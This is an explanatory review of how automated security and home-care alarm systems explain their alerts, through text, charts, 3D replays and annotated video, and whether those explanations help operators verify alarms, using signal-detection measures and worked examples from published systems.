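# Text, graphical and video explanations of automated security alarms, and whether they help operators verify alerts

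## Automated alarms and the people who check them

An automated surveillance system analyses data from cameras and other sensors and sends a person an alert, or alarm, when something may need a human response. The operator who receives it usually sits in a control room and supervises many cameras at once. The operator has to verify the alert by deciding whether the reported event is real. Engineers who design high-security sites call this alarm assessment, which *Video performance for high security applications* defines as "the human validation of a sensor alarm".

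Many systems now show operators an explanation of why they raised an alert, in addition to the alert itself and the raw footage. The explanation may be a sentence, a chart, an animation, or a box around a figure in the video. It is meant to help operators judge the alarm better and trust the system about as much as it deserves. Judging whether it does so requires knowing what operators do with an alert, how quickly they do it, and how often alerts are wrong.

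### One alert, from sensor to dispatch

A person standing at the fence of a storage depot at two in the morning is an ordinary case for an automated security alarm. *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011), the British Home Office's since-withdrawn guide to its test footage for video-analysis software, listed people in the "sterile zone" between two security fences among the events that such software had to report.

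Software called a detector scores each frame from a camera on the fence line for how strongly some part of it resembles a person. A score above a set threshold counts as a detection. A single detection is a poor basis for an alarm because a camera running at 25 frames a second produces about 2.2 million frames a day. If every detection raised an alarm, a detector that erred on one frame in 100,000 would still raise about twenty false alarms a day per camera. To reduce false alarms, *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes software that pools detections over several frames before it raises an alarm, removes duplicates, and sends the marked-up frame to the operator's screen.

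The other information available to the operator varies between control rooms. *Intrusion Alarm Assessment*, a guidance page from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), recommends video capture that allows instant playback of the moment when the alarm tripped. For *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) used a simulated control room at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They gave people video from five seconds before and after each alarm, a "live" view, and an overhead plan with the alarming sector and the camera's direction. An operator can also steer a movable camera towards the fence, but CPNI, the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, warns that the camera then stops covering its previous area.

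All this competes for operators' attention with everything else on their screens. *See no evil*, a review by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues of research on people who monitor closed-circuit television (CCTV), cites control rooms with up to 50 screens to watch at once and operators responsible for up to 175 cameras. Those figures come from studies dated 2004 and 2005.

The operator then confirms the alert and sends guards, or dismisses it. *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization* (Bandlow, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes the sequence at a guarded site, where the operator must judge the first alarm valid and guards must then interrupt the intruder before he finishes. Every second spent checking the alarm leaves the guards less time. The paper's illustrative model uses assumed rather than measured times of 45 seconds for a check and another 70 for the guards.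 At 45 seconds a check, one post staffed around the clock could clear at most 1,920 alarms a day, and it cleared fewer when alarms arrived at random in the model and had to queue. With one operator and the most sensitive sensors, the queue never cleared, and the modelled chance of stopping the intruder fell to zero.

If reading an explanation adds ten seconds to each check and saves none, the maximum number of checks drops from 1,920 to about 1,570. Experienced people may need very little time to look at the pictures. SEN.news' *Trained CCTV operators delay decisions for accuracy* reports a university study in which operators from Manchester City Council's control room watched clips of urban scenes and waited about two seconds before rating how suspicious each one looked. That is a different task from checking an alarm, but few people could read a paragraph in two seconds.

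### Why so many alarms are false

Missing an intruder can do a site far more harm than checking a false alarm, so designers set thresholds low. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach. The system raises an alarm at the slightest deviation from normal, and most of those alarms are false. Nguyen, Feng and Liu (2015), in *Hotspot*, also report that a more sensitive setting on a video detector catches more true events but produces more false alarms. Bandlow and colleagues assumed in their model that raising a sensor's chance of detecting an intruder from 0.3 to 0.9 would multiply its daily alarms by ten.

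How much false alarms matter depends on who has to deal with them. When the Home Office scored software, it gave false alarms more weight for alerting a person in real time than for triggering a recording for later study.

Some of these alarms come from equipment that is working as intended. Campus Security Today's *Reducing Nuisance Alarms* (2022) uses "nuisance alarm" for one that wind, vegetation, an animal or a harmless person sets off. When a harmless person sets off the alarm, whether the alert is true can depend on its wording. If a night-shift electrician is at the fence, "person at fence" is true even though no guard needs to respond, but "intruder" is false. Researchers studying verification therefore have to specify which claim operators are judging before scoring their answers.

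Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms, but the ones that remain may be harder for operators to recognise. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined face recognition, where a person reviews the matches that an algorithm proposes. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but reviewers found the remaining ones harder to spot, presumably because only close lookalikes pass a strict threshold. The reviewers were untrained and were comparing faces, so the size of the effect may not carry over to perimeter alarms. The mechanism plausibly does, because a detector strict enough to ignore a plastic bag will still sometimes be triggered by something that closely resembles a person.

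### Scoring the operator's decisions

Each check ends in one of four ways.

| | Operator confirms | Operator dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| Alert is real | Correct confirmation (a "hit") | Miss |
| Alert is false | False confirmation | Correct dismissal |

Here, a miss means that an operator dismisses a real alarm. If the detector never reacts to a person at the fence, the operator gets no alert and no explanation can help. Bandlow and colleagues calculate the whole site's chance of detection by multiplying the sensor's chance of reacting by the operator's chance of judging the alarm correctly. If those chances are 0.9 and 0.7, the site's chance of detection is 0.63.

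The base rate is the share of alerts shown to the operator that are real. Precision is the share of positive calls that are correct, and it can be calculated for the detector or the operator. The detector's precision is the operator's base rate, because the detector's positive calls are the alerts the operator sees. The operator's precision is the number of correct confirmations divided by all confirmations.

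Accuracy is a bad measure of how well operators verify alerts when real events are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are real, a base rate of 2%. An operator who confirms 18 of the 20 real alerts and 49 of the 980 false ones judges about 95% of all alerts correctly, but has a precision of 18/67, or 27%. An operator who dismissed every alert without looking would have an accuracy of 98%.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, offers better ones. Let H be the hit rate, correct confirmations divided by all real alerts, and F the false-confirmation rate, false confirmations divided by all false alerts. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then, in the form that Wiczorek and Meyer use:

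sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response criterion: c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the operator tells real alerts from false ones. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence the operator wants before confirming an alert, so a higher c means a greater readiness to dismiss. The operator above has H = 0.90 and F = 0.05, which gives d′ of about 2.9 and c of about 0.2. If the same operator becomes more sceptical, and c rises to 0.6 while d′ stays the same, they confirm 16 of the 20 real alerts and about 18 of the false ones. Precision rises from 27% to 47%, but the operator misses two more intruders and is no better at telling real alerts from false ones. An explanation could easily shift the criterion in either direction, and someone who looked only at precision, or only at hits, would mistake the shift for an improvement or a failure.

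People seem to become less willing to report a threat when threats are rare. In *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science*, Speed, Wooy and colleagues (2018) had 58 people search for a letter in 1,000 displays. For one group, only the last display contained the letter, and one person out of 14 found it. However, nobody found the last letter in the group where one display in ten contained it either, which the researchers could not explain. Their later experiment used simulated perimeter alarms. It had only 12 participants, none recruited as a security professional, and the attacks proved too easy to spot. Even so, participants leaned further towards answering "no threat" as attacks became rarer. Real guards may see no attack in a whole career, so attacks are far rarer for them than in either experiment.

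### Trust, reliance and faithfulness

Trust is an attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is what the operator does with the system's advice, so researchers can measure it only from the operator's decisions. Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong.

How much people say they trust an aid can differ from how much they follow it. Wiczorek and Meyer asked 80 students to judge from the length of bars whether products were faulty, first alone and then with an automated aid. Half of them learned after every decision whether they had been right. This feedback made students follow the aid more closely but did not change their trust ratings. Students whose aid was less sensitive than they were gave it low trust ratings but still partly followed it, and their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.8 to 1.6. Students with a much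 better aid (d′ of 2.6) and no feedback reached only 2.0 because they did not follow it enough.

Wiczorek and Meyer divide the behaviour further into "compliance", which is acting on an alarm, and "reliance", which they use more narrowly to mean not acting when there is no alarm. Trust after training correlated with reliance (0.31) but showed no link to compliance, the part of the behaviour involved in verification. The participants were students looking at bars, which is very different from guards looking at fences, but the result is still reason enough not to interpret a rise in trust scores as a change in how people treat alerts.

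Explanations need a similar distinction between being persuasive, which means convincing the operator, and being faithful, which means reflecting what actually caused the system's output. Suppose a fence post, still warm from the day, sets off a thermal camera, and the alert reads "A person is standing at the fence, looking in." This explanation is fluent and specific, but it hides the cause. An operator could use a duller description, such as "Warm upright shape beside the fence, no movement", to dismiss the alarm.

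Systems that write such sentences may well produce unfaithful ones. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) analysed 263 false hazard alarms from a vision-language model, which takes images or video as input and produces text about them. The alarms concerned construction-site images in which the objects were safely far apart. In 154 cases (59%), the researchers could read the correct placement from the model's internal signals, but the model still raised the alarm. If it had also cited a dangerously short distance as its reason, that reason would have sounded right but contradicted both the scene and the model's internal signals. This last point is an inference, because the study examined alarms and not written reasons.

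### Four forms of explanation

A text explanation of an alarm about the person at the fence might read, "One adult has stood at the north fence for 40 seconds, facing the gate." Vision-language models can now write such lines from footage, and *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for police and intelligence work that turns surveillance video into text in this way.

A chart shows the system's numbers. It could plot the detector's score over the past minute, with a line at the threshold, so the operator can tell a brief spike from a steady signal.

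A replay is an animation that software rebuilds from sensor readings or from the system's inferences. It might show a figure walking up to the fence and stopping, on a map or in a 3D model of the depot. Nguyen and colleagues mention roughly similar surveillance displays, which place detected objects in a 3D simulation of the site and suit tasks such as retracing a route. A replay can look like a recording, but it contains only what the system inferred, so if the detector mistook a fox for a person, the replay shows a person.

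Annotated video adds boxes, outlines, tracks, heatmaps or labels to the recorded footage. The operator sees a red rectangle around the figure and can look inside it. If the figure is a fox, the operator can still see that, though the label may read "person".

### The clip as evidence

Footage is therefore evidence about the scene, and an operator can use it to check the detector without any explanation. If a trial gave one group the alert, the clip and a text explanation, and another group only the alert, the clip's effect would look like an effect of the text. The right comparison is the clip plus the explanation against the clip alone, on the same alerts and under the same time limit. For annotated video, the control is the identical clip without the markings.

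Asking operators which screen they prefer is also "insufficient", as Speed, Wooy and colleagues point out, because people often do not know how good their decisions are. They propose an experiment with working operators, a mix of real events and non-events, and the old interface as the baseline.

Explanations might make operators more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions. Wiczorek and Meyer cite earlier research in which extra information about a task increased people's overconfidence more than their accuracy, and their own data include a small example of this. Among students with the poor aid, those who received feedback reported somewhat more confidence than those who did not (3.3 against 3.0 on a five-point scale), but their sensitivity was almost the same (1.61 against 1.60).

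## How a system writes the reason for an alarm

Software can produce the reason for an alarm in two ways. It can record the steps that led to the alarm and put them into words to report its cause. Alternatively, a separate model can examine the footage afterwards and describe what seems to be happening. Both methods may produce the same sentence. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the alarm would have changed if the thing mentioned in the text had been different. If a detector reacted to a warm fence post, a later description of a man walking past may be accurate, but removing the man would not have stopped the alarm.

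Suppose an electrician on the night shift walks along the depot's north fence at two in the morning. He stops for 40 seconds to shine a torch on a junction box, and meanwhile a bottle breaks in the street outside. Several kinds of system might raise an alarm, and each would write a different reason for it.

### Rules put into words

An older approach builds text from tracked objects. *Automatic human behaviour recognition and explanation for CCTV video surveillance* (Robertson, Reid and Brady, 2008) describes software that writes reports on footage from a single fixed camera in a city. It turns the video into simple statements about what each person is doing, then uses rules to combine these into an explanation of how people are interacting. An experienced analyst has to guide the system's training first.

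*Intelligent surveillance system with integration of heterogeneous information for intrusion detection* (Castro, Delgado and colleagues, 2011) describes a rule system from the University of Granada in enough detail to follow one alarm through it. Other programs analyse the video and supply the system with tracked people and vehicles, classified sounds and signals from motion sensors. The system converts these into entries in an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of thing that can exist in a scene and the properties they can have. A tracked object's entry holds its position, its qualities (for example "person", with a degree of belief of 0.8) and its actions, with their start and end times.

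An expert then writes rules for the site. Each rule has the form "if an object of a certain type performs a certain action, the alarm level rises by a certain proportion." The system applies each rule in three steps.

1. For each object, it takes the lowest of three numbers: the belief that the object is of the right type, the belief that the action happened, and the action's recency. An action still under way has a recency of 1, and a finished one fades to 0 over a period that the expert sets.
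2. It keeps the highest result among all the objects in the scene, w.
3. It raises the alarm level A, which starts at 0 and cannot exceed 1, by (1 − A) × w × p, where p is the rule's weight.

Castro and colleagues gave a weight of 0.8 to each of three events at their test site: a person going round the building, a sensor picking up breaking glass, and a person breaking glass. Suppose the depot uses the same weights, and the tracker assigns a belief of 0.8 to the electrician being a person and 0.9 to his going round the building. The first rule multiplies the lower belief by the weight, which raises the alarm level to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A microphone then classifies the bottle as breaking glass with a belief of 0.7, and the second rule raises the level to 0.84. The system also attributes sounds to any person or vehicle close to where they occurred. The electrician is close enough, so the third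 rule also fires, and the same bottle raises the level a second time, to 0.93.

The alarm record stores the objects that changed the level, with only the actions and qualities involved, and a text version for the operator. The electrician's alert might read:

> Intrusion alarm, level 0.93. Person went round the building. Breaking glass detected. Person broke glass.

This is a reported cause, because each of the last three statements matches a rule that raised the level. Without the last one, the level would have stopped at 0.84. That statement is false, since the electrician broke nothing, but the explanation is faithful to the system, which made the error. "Breaking glass detected near person" would be just as faithful and would show the operator that the system had relied only on distance. A rule system also leaves out anything its rules do not cover, so this alert could not mention the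 torch or the electrician's uniform.

Castro and colleagues tested their rules on 20 simulated situations. Eleven of the 12 intrusions reached a level of at least 0.7, but the other reached only 0.32, lower than one of the harmless situations (0.4). Because the test did not use output from real cameras, it does not show how often tracking errors would appear in the text.

Calavia, Baladrón and colleagues (2012), in *A Semantic Autonomous Video Surveillance System for Dense Camera Networks*, applied rules to much cruder information. Their cheap, low-resolution cameras send only the size, speed, position and direction of moving objects. During a learning period, the software groups the objects' paths into routes and labels each route as a road or a sidewalk according to the average size and speed of the objects that use it. It then classifies new objects by similar measurements. In one example,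 an object 2 wide and 4 high counts as a pedestrian. Because the pedestrian is on a road and away from a crossing, a rule raises the alarm "pedestrianOnPavement" if the situation lasts for a minimum time.

"Pavement" here means the road surface, as in American English. A British operator would take the alarm to mean that a pedestrian was on the sidewalk, where people normally walk. The word "pedestrian" is also too specific, because the system has established only that something about the size of a pedestrian moved. A loose tarpaulin flapping at the fence could meet the same condition.

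Calavia and colleagues argue that 100% detection with no false alarms is "usual" for the rule stage if the earlier stages have characterised the scene properly and the ontology contains the right conditions, but those requirements are hard to meet. In their own tests, the software found the lanes in simple highway scenes without error, but in more complex scenes it produced many false routes for small objects such as people. If the software mistook a stretch of grass for a road, the alarm would still come with a precise explanation that was faithful to the system's reasoning.

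### A probabilistic model over a neural network's labels

Roy, Nourani and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models*, replaced hand-written rules with relationships learned from labelled video. In their system, a neural network first gives each frame labels from a fixed list, with 28 entries for cooking videos and 57 for laboratory videos. A probabilistic model then treats those labels as readings from an unreliable sensor and estimates which labels are true.

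The model learns which labels tend to occur together and how they carry over from one frame to the next. If xₜ stands for the network's labels for frame t, and yₜ for the true labels, the model estimates

P(yₜ | xₜ, yₜ₋₁)

which is the probability of the true labels given the network's labels for this frame and the true labels one frame earlier. If the network detects a knife in every frame but one, the model can infer that the knife was probably there throughout. Roy and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true labels with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels in both sets by the number in either. The second layer raised it from 0.63 to 0.83 on the laboratory videos, but only from 0.861 to 0.867 on the cooking videos.

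A user asks the system a yes/no question about an action, an object and a location, such as whether the person took a knife out of the drawer. The system has already divided the video into segments and labeled each with its most probable combination of action, object and location. If a segment matches all three parts of the question, the system answers yes. Otherwise it answers no and looks for segments that match two parts, or one if there are none. For the knife question, it might return the segment in which the person took a peeler out of the drawer.

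The user gets the answer, the relevant video segments, a ranked list of likely combinations for each segment, and a separate score for each part. In an example from Roy and colleagues, the system might score "cut" at 100% but "carrot" at only 60%, because the object could be an orange.

Roy and colleagues did not test the system on security alarms, although they mention a supermarket camera that flags a shopper as a possible use. Suppose someone retrained it on footage of the depot and had it raise an alarm whenever the answer to "Did a person cut the fence?" was yes. A simple template could turn its output for the electrician into this alert (the numbers are invented):

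> A person cut the fence between 02:00:10 and 02:00:50. The most likely event is a cut to the north side of the fence (0.48), and the next most likely is a touch to the north side of the fence (0.41). The scores are 52% for "cut" and 93% for "fence".

The alarm is false, but the alert gives the operator a good idea of where to look. It also shows that the second possibility is almost as likely as the first, and that the doubt is about what the man is doing, not where he is. The message "A person cut the fence" would have left out all of this information.

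Roy and colleagues call their explanations faithful because the same probabilistic model produces both the answer and the evidence. Many other methods train a second model to imitate the first and then explain the second, with no guarantee that the two work alike. However, the claim of faithfulness covers only the probabilistic layer, so the explanation traces the answer back to the neural network's labels but not to the pixels. If the network labelled the frames "cut" because of a glint from the torch, the alert would not show this.

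Because the probabilistic layer learns that labels persist, it could smooth away a real event that lasts only a few frames, such as a quick snip with wire cutters. The alert can also use only labels from the fixed list, so the system cannot make up an object outside it. But if "junction box" is not on the list, the system has to leave the box out or use a wrong label such as "fence". Roy and colleagues also assumed that each video shows only one person. With two people at the fence, the system might combine one person's action with an object the other was holding.

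### Text from a vision-language model

A vision-language model can describe objects that nobody listed beforehand, such as a torch or a junction box, but it can also describe things that are not there. In *Live-E2T*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to limit such a model to what the footage shows by dividing the work into three stages.

In the first stage, software analyses single frames and tags the people, the objects, the actions that connect them and the type of place. A language component uses the tags to write a short description of the frame, which the system stores with a timestamp. The real-time version processed about 1.3 frames a second, so the text omits any action that falls between two processed frames.

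The second stage removes repeated events. The system converts each description into a vector, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and compares it with the vectors already stored. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the new description joins an existing group, and the system keeps only the description nearest the group's centre. Forty seconds of "a man stands by the fence" could therefore shrink to one line. This keeps the system fast but can remove context that a verdict depends on, such as how long the man stood there. Wang and colleagues found that removing repeats slightly worsened the explanations unless they had also trained the language model to reason in steps.

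In the third stage, that language model reads the remaining descriptions and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, a method known as chain of thought. It first lists the people, objects and actions, next judges them in context (a fight in a boxing ring is different from a fight in a park), and then arranges events into a timeline. Wang and colleagues trained the model on examples that another language model, GPT-4.1, had drafted and human experts had corrected.

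The language model in the third stage works only from text and has no access to the video. If the first stage turns the electrician's torch into "a tool", the third has no picture to check it against and may build on the mistake:

> A man in dark clothing is using a cutting tool on the north fence. His behaviour suggests an attempted break-in.

The alert correctly describes the man, his dark clothing and the north fence. However, the cutting tool is actually a torch, and the break-in is a guess about what the man intends. The alert words all of these details with the same confidence and has no figure like the 52% in the previous alert to show which part is doubtful.

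Some of Wang and colleagues' published sample outputs seem to contain much larger inventions. A rival system described one snowy clip as two people grappling near a fence and some houses. Live-E2T's report describes a "terrorist" abducting victims on a ski slope, in a street and at a ski resort. For another clip, rival systems described either a woman walking through a room and interacting with a child on a couch, or a fight at a wedding, while Live-E2T reported a terrorist aiming a weapon in a jail cell. These accounts cannot all be right. Footage of a fight cannot show that someone is a terrorist, and the word's use in reports on two unrelated clips suggests that it came from the model's training rather than the images. Wang and colleagues present the samples as evidence of the system's accuracy, but they acknowledge that it has difficulty linking people and objects across frames and that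 this "can lead to erroneous causal inferences".

Live-E2T's text falls between a report of what caused the verdict and a description written afterwards. The frame descriptions are part of the cause, because the language model has nothing else to judge. The written reasoning comes before the verdict and can influence it, but nothing in the design forces the verdict to follow from it. Wang and colleagues call the reasoning "transparent and auditable", but they did not test whether changing a step would change the verdict. An operator can therefore check the reasoning without learning whether the system relied on it.

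### What the writing model receives from the detector

Other systems combine a vision-language model with a separate detector. How well the text can report the cause of an alarm then depends on what the detector passes to the model.

*PrismVAU* (Erregue, Nasrollahi and Escalera) scores each frame by comparing it with two written passages, one about a normal scene and one about an abnormal scene. A vision-language model then receives the video with a summary of those scores, including the highest score and when it occurred. The model is instructed to treat the summary as a preliminary signal, analyse the footage itself, and return its own score and a description of up to 100 characters. The summary therefore shows when the frame scores peaked and how high they were, but not what in the footage raised them.

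With this method, the written reason could easily differ from what caused the alarm. For one collection of test videos, the abnormal passage describes an alley at night with shadows, graffiti, clutter and people in dark clothes. A detector using that passage might give the electrician a high score largely because the depot is dark. The vision-language model would then look for something suspicious in what he was doing, and the operator would not learn that darkness had set off the alarm.

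PrismVAU uses the language model's score to refine the detector's, so the model contributes to the final decision. But the output format puts the score before the description. Language models generate text in order, so the description cannot have influenced the score.

The explanation can also repeat the instructions, which list warning signs such as sudden acceleration, unusual crowd clustering and suspicious objects. In one published exchange, a user asked PrismVAU why a scene of two people entering an elevator was normal. The model replied that these signs were absent, in almost the same words as the instructions. That answer could fit nearly any quiet scene, so it does little to help an operator check this one.

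Other samples contain doubtful or wrong causes. PrismVAU attributed a gas station fire to someone using a phone near the pump, and Erregue and colleagues say it took this cause from textual clues. It also described a car crashing into a person, but they acknowledge that the car crashed while avoiding the person.

*TargetVAU* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to identify which person in a scene is behaving abnormally. A separately trained detector scores the frames, and the system selects more frames from the high-scoring parts. It then builds a graph that connects the people in those frames to one another and follows each person over time. A language model takes this graph, the wider scene and a question, and outputs the number assigned to the abnormal person and a written reason.

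The detector thus influences which frames the language model receives, but the model isn't given the reason for their scores. If car headlights sweeping across the fence had caused the high scores, most of the selected frames would come from that moment. The language model might then identify the electrician as the cause of the alarm simply because he was the only person in them. In a busier scene, it could identify the wrong person, because the system tracks people partly by matching the boxes around them from frame to frame and might swap the ID numbers of two people who cross paths.

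One way to narrow the gap is to give the detector's location evidence to the writing model. *Text-guided Fine-Grained Video Anomaly Understanding* (2025) converts the detector's heatmap of suspicious image areas into input for the language model. The text is then more likely to describe the right part of the scene, although the heatmap shows where the detector reacted, not why. According to *TAU-Bench* (2026), models without such a connection may write plausible descriptions that do not follow the same abnormal event from beginning to end. In *SRVAU-R1*, Zhao, Cao and Ye (2026) instead train a model to criticise and revise its initial reasoning. This may correct mistakes about the footage, but it does not by itself ensure that a later description records what triggered a separate detector.

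Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, avoid the gap by using the text itself to detect abnormal events. Their system finds objects in the video and pairs those that are close together. It cuts out two images of each pair, or of each object on its own, taken one second apart, and a vision-language model describes the activity in a sentence. The system first does this with normal footage from the same camera and stores a varied set of the resulting sentences. It then compares each new sentence with the stored ones:

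score = 1 − (similarity to the closest normal sentence)

Suppose the model writes "A man is shining a light on a box by a fence", and the closest stored sentence is "A man is walking along a fence", with a similarity of 0.6. The score is 0.4, which would raise an alarm if the threshold were 0.3. The score depends on both sentences, so a complete explanation would also show the operator the closest normal sentence. An operator who read both could see that the light and the box caused the alarm, and might remember that an electrician was on duty.

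An invented detail does more damage in this design because it can set off the alarm as well as explain it. If the model wrongly writes "A man is cutting a fence", the score rises because the sentence is unlike anything in the normal set, and the operator then sees the same invented detail as the reason for the alert. The question put to the model can encourage such errors because it includes the object detector's label. If the detector has labelled a fox as a person, the system asks the model what the person is doing.

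Mumcu and colleagues also combine their method with others that compare objects' size and path through the scene. They use the largest of the separate differences as the combined score, so an unusual path could raise the alarm while the sentence shown to the operator describes something ordinary.

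## How charts, replays and annotated video show the reason for an alarm

A visual explanation can help operators tell evidence from the system's guess by showing the sensor readings or footage next to what the system concluded from them. A written explanation can hide this difference by stating a reading and a guess in exactly the same way, and some visual designs hide it too.

### A home-care alarm in three forms

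*An Approach for Representing Sensor Data to Validate Alerts* (Muñoz, Serrano and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that combines text, charts and a replay. It was developed in Murcia, Spain, for checking alarms from the homes of elderly people who live alone. A carer at an alarm centre receives an alert about a place they cannot see and must decide whether to send help. This is close to a security operator's task, except that the residents are not trying to fool the sensors, as an intruder might.

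The alarms come from a system called Necesity, which ran in about a hundred houses in a pilot project. To protect the occupants' privacy, it uses no cameras. It has a motion sensor in each room the occupant uses, pressure pads in the bed and favourite chairs, and a switch on the front door. From these signals, it infers which room the occupant is in and whether she is active, resting or asleep. It raises an alarm if she seems to have been still for too long. About 10% of its alerts concern possible dangers such as falls, and the tool is for checking these. The rest report technical faults such as low batteries.

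The developers added the three displays one at a time, starting with a panel of three charts. The top chart has a line for each sensor, which rises when the sensor is active. The other two plot the room and the activity that Necesity has inferred. A carer can use the panel to spot a faulty sensor, such as one that switches on and off very quickly, but needs training to tell from the charts what is happening in the house.

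The replay, which came next, animates a 3D model of the house from Necesity's records. Software builds the model from a file that lists the rooms, their connections and their sensors. A figure of a woman appears in the room where Necesity inferred the person was. A floor turns red when a motion sensor detects movement there, and a bed or sofa turns red when its sensor detects pressure. A caption gives the inferred activity. The carer can pause the animation, change its speed or jump from one event to the next.

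The developers finally added a text report because neither display described a possible cause in words. The report lists the main situations before the alarm, with a safety level and any complications for each. The carer can click an item to read the reason for it.

When an alert arrives, the tool loads the previous 24 hours of readings and presents the text report first, so the carer reads the system's conclusion before seeing any of the evidence. The carer then checks the report against the charts, the replay or both, as many times as necessary, before dismissing the alert or starting an emergency procedure.

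### The woman in the hall

Muñoz and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two real alarms. The first came from the home of a woman whose relative sometimes stays overnight. She was asleep when he came in at 02:08:08 and set off the front-door switch and the hall's motion sensor. He then went to his bedroom, which has no sensors. Movement in the hall had stopped by 02:20:08, and 30 minutes later Necesity raised an alarm in case she had fallen there.

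The pad in her bed had registered pressure throughout. But pads sometimes stay active after a person gets up, so Necesity prioritizes motion sensors when the two indicate different locations. It had therefore recorded her location as the hall.

The text report comes from a second program, which analyses the same readings. For each possible conclusion, it builds an argument from the readings and the rule that links them to that conclusion. If two arguments conflict, it applies a criterion to choose between them. On this night, it produced the following reasoning.

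1. The bed pad is active, so the woman is in the bedroom. There has been pressure on the bed and no movement in the room for five minutes, so she is asleep.
2. At 02:08:08, the motion sensor places her in the hall. She cannot be in two rooms, and motion sensors normally have priority, so she is in the hall.
3. There was no movement in the hall in the minute before the door opened, but there was some in the minute after. Someone has therefore come in, and she has company.
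4. It is night, and her profile says that she may have company at night. In this situation the bed pad has priority over movement in other rooms, so she is back in the bedroom, asleep and safe.
5. The hall is now a rejected location with its own 30-minute timer. When the timer runs out at 02:50:08, the program records a possible false alarm.

The carer can compare the results with the readings.

| Time | Sensor readings | Replay | Text report |
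|---|---|---|---|
| 00:08:08 | Pressure on the bed | Woman in the bedroom, "Sleep" | Asleep, safe |
| 02:08:08 | Front door opens, movement in the hall, pressure on the bed | Woman in the hall, "Active" | Has company, asleep in the bedroom, safe |
| 02:20:08 | No movement in the hall, pressure on the bed | Woman in the hall | No new entry |
| 02:50:08 | No change | Woman in the hall, "InactiveAlarm" | Possible false alarm caused by the companion, safe |

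The replay explains the alarm more faithfully than the text does, because it shows the mistake about the woman's location that led Necesity to raise the alarm. The text correctly describes what happened in the house, but it comes from a program that did not raise the alarm. That program briefly made the same mistake in step 2, which Muñoz and colleagues left out of the text to avoid confusing the carer.

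The carer is expected to resolve the disagreement by looking more closely at the replay. The bed stays red while the figure is in the hall, and a black cross marks an adjoining room that has no sensors. A carer who learns that this is the relative's room can work out where he went.

The text could have been dangerously wrong if the bed pad had stuck. Suppose the relative's arrival had woken the woman, and she had got up and fallen in the hall while the pad stayed active. Under the published rules, the program would still have classed her as in bed, then as asleep once the bedroom had been still for five minutes, and reported a possible false alarm. The chart would have shown a brief rise in the line for the bedroom's motion sensor, but the carer would have had to notice this clue after reading that the woman was safe.

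The second case has a similar weakness. Necesity raised an alarm because a woman had been still on her sofa for 108 minutes. The second program produced one argument that she was in danger, because she had exceeded her normal nap time, and another that she was safe, because she had also slept less than seven hours the night before. It chose the second argument because that one used more information. However, a woman who slept badly and then fainted on the sofa would produce the same readings, and the program would class her as safe until she had exceeded her normal nap time by an hour.

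The chart is probably better for checking that she had slept badly, because it shows a whole night of switches between "Active" and "Sleep" at once. With the replay, the carer would have to watch the bedroom floor repeatedly turn red.

Both alarms in the demonstration were false, so it does not show a carer using the tool to confirm a real emergency. The carer's use of each display is also hypothetical. In 2012, Muñoz and colleagues were running usability tests with carers and designing experiments to measure how many false alarms the tool helped to detect and how long this took. They do not seem to have published any results. The two planned measures would not have been enough to evaluate the tool, because they leave out real emergencies that a carer dismisses.

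### What a replay gains and loses

A replay shows more detail than the sensor readings contain. The hall sensor registered only that something had moved, but the software drew a woman standing in the hall. Necesity tracks one occupant, so the replay left out the relative who had caused the movement. A replay shows a sensor error as a real event, while on a chart the error may look like a line that does not fit with the others.

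The Murcia replay offers some protection because it shows sensor readings as colours and the system's conclusion as a figure. If it had shown only the figure, the carer could not have used it to find the mistake. The colours can also be wrong, since a stuck pad keeps an empty bed red.

In return, the replay lets a carer review events in a home where a camera would be unacceptable. It may also save time. In the first case, the alarm came 2 hours and 42 minutes after the first reading in the table, but a carer could go through the important events in a few steps. Muñoz and colleagues give no timings, so the size of any saving is unknown.

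These gains are smaller at a site with cameras, because the clip shows details that a generic figure lacks, such as the electrician's torch and uniform. A replay is more useful there for retracing a route that no single camera recorded.

### Measuring how strange a scene is

An operator may see a clip and still not understand why the system selected it. Smith-Renner, Rua and Colony (2019) address this problem in *Towards an Explainable Threat Detection Tool*, which describes DAART, a system their company developed with US Air Force funding for forward military bases. At a new base, nobody can give the software a complete list of threats, and even normal activity is unknown at first, so DAART learns what is normal from its sensors and alerts the operator to anything unusual.

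For this it uses an existing method called GANomaly, which consists of three neural networks. The first compresses a video frame, x, into a short list of numbers, z, and uses the list to build a copy of the frame, x′. The second compresses the copy into another list, z′. The third tries to tell copies from real frames, which forces the first to make better copies. During training, the networks receive only normal frames and learn to reduce the differences between x and x′ and between z and z′. In use,

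anomaly score = distance between z and z′

This example uses lists of two numbers, though real encodings are much longer. An ordinary night at the depot's fence might give z = (0.3, 0.5) and z′ = (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.1. When the electrician shines his torch, the networks copy the scene badly because it was not in their training. The two lists might then be (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2), a distance of 0.5.

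The operator cannot tell from this score what was unusual or where it was, because no number in the list stands for a torch or a person, and the networks process the whole frame at once.

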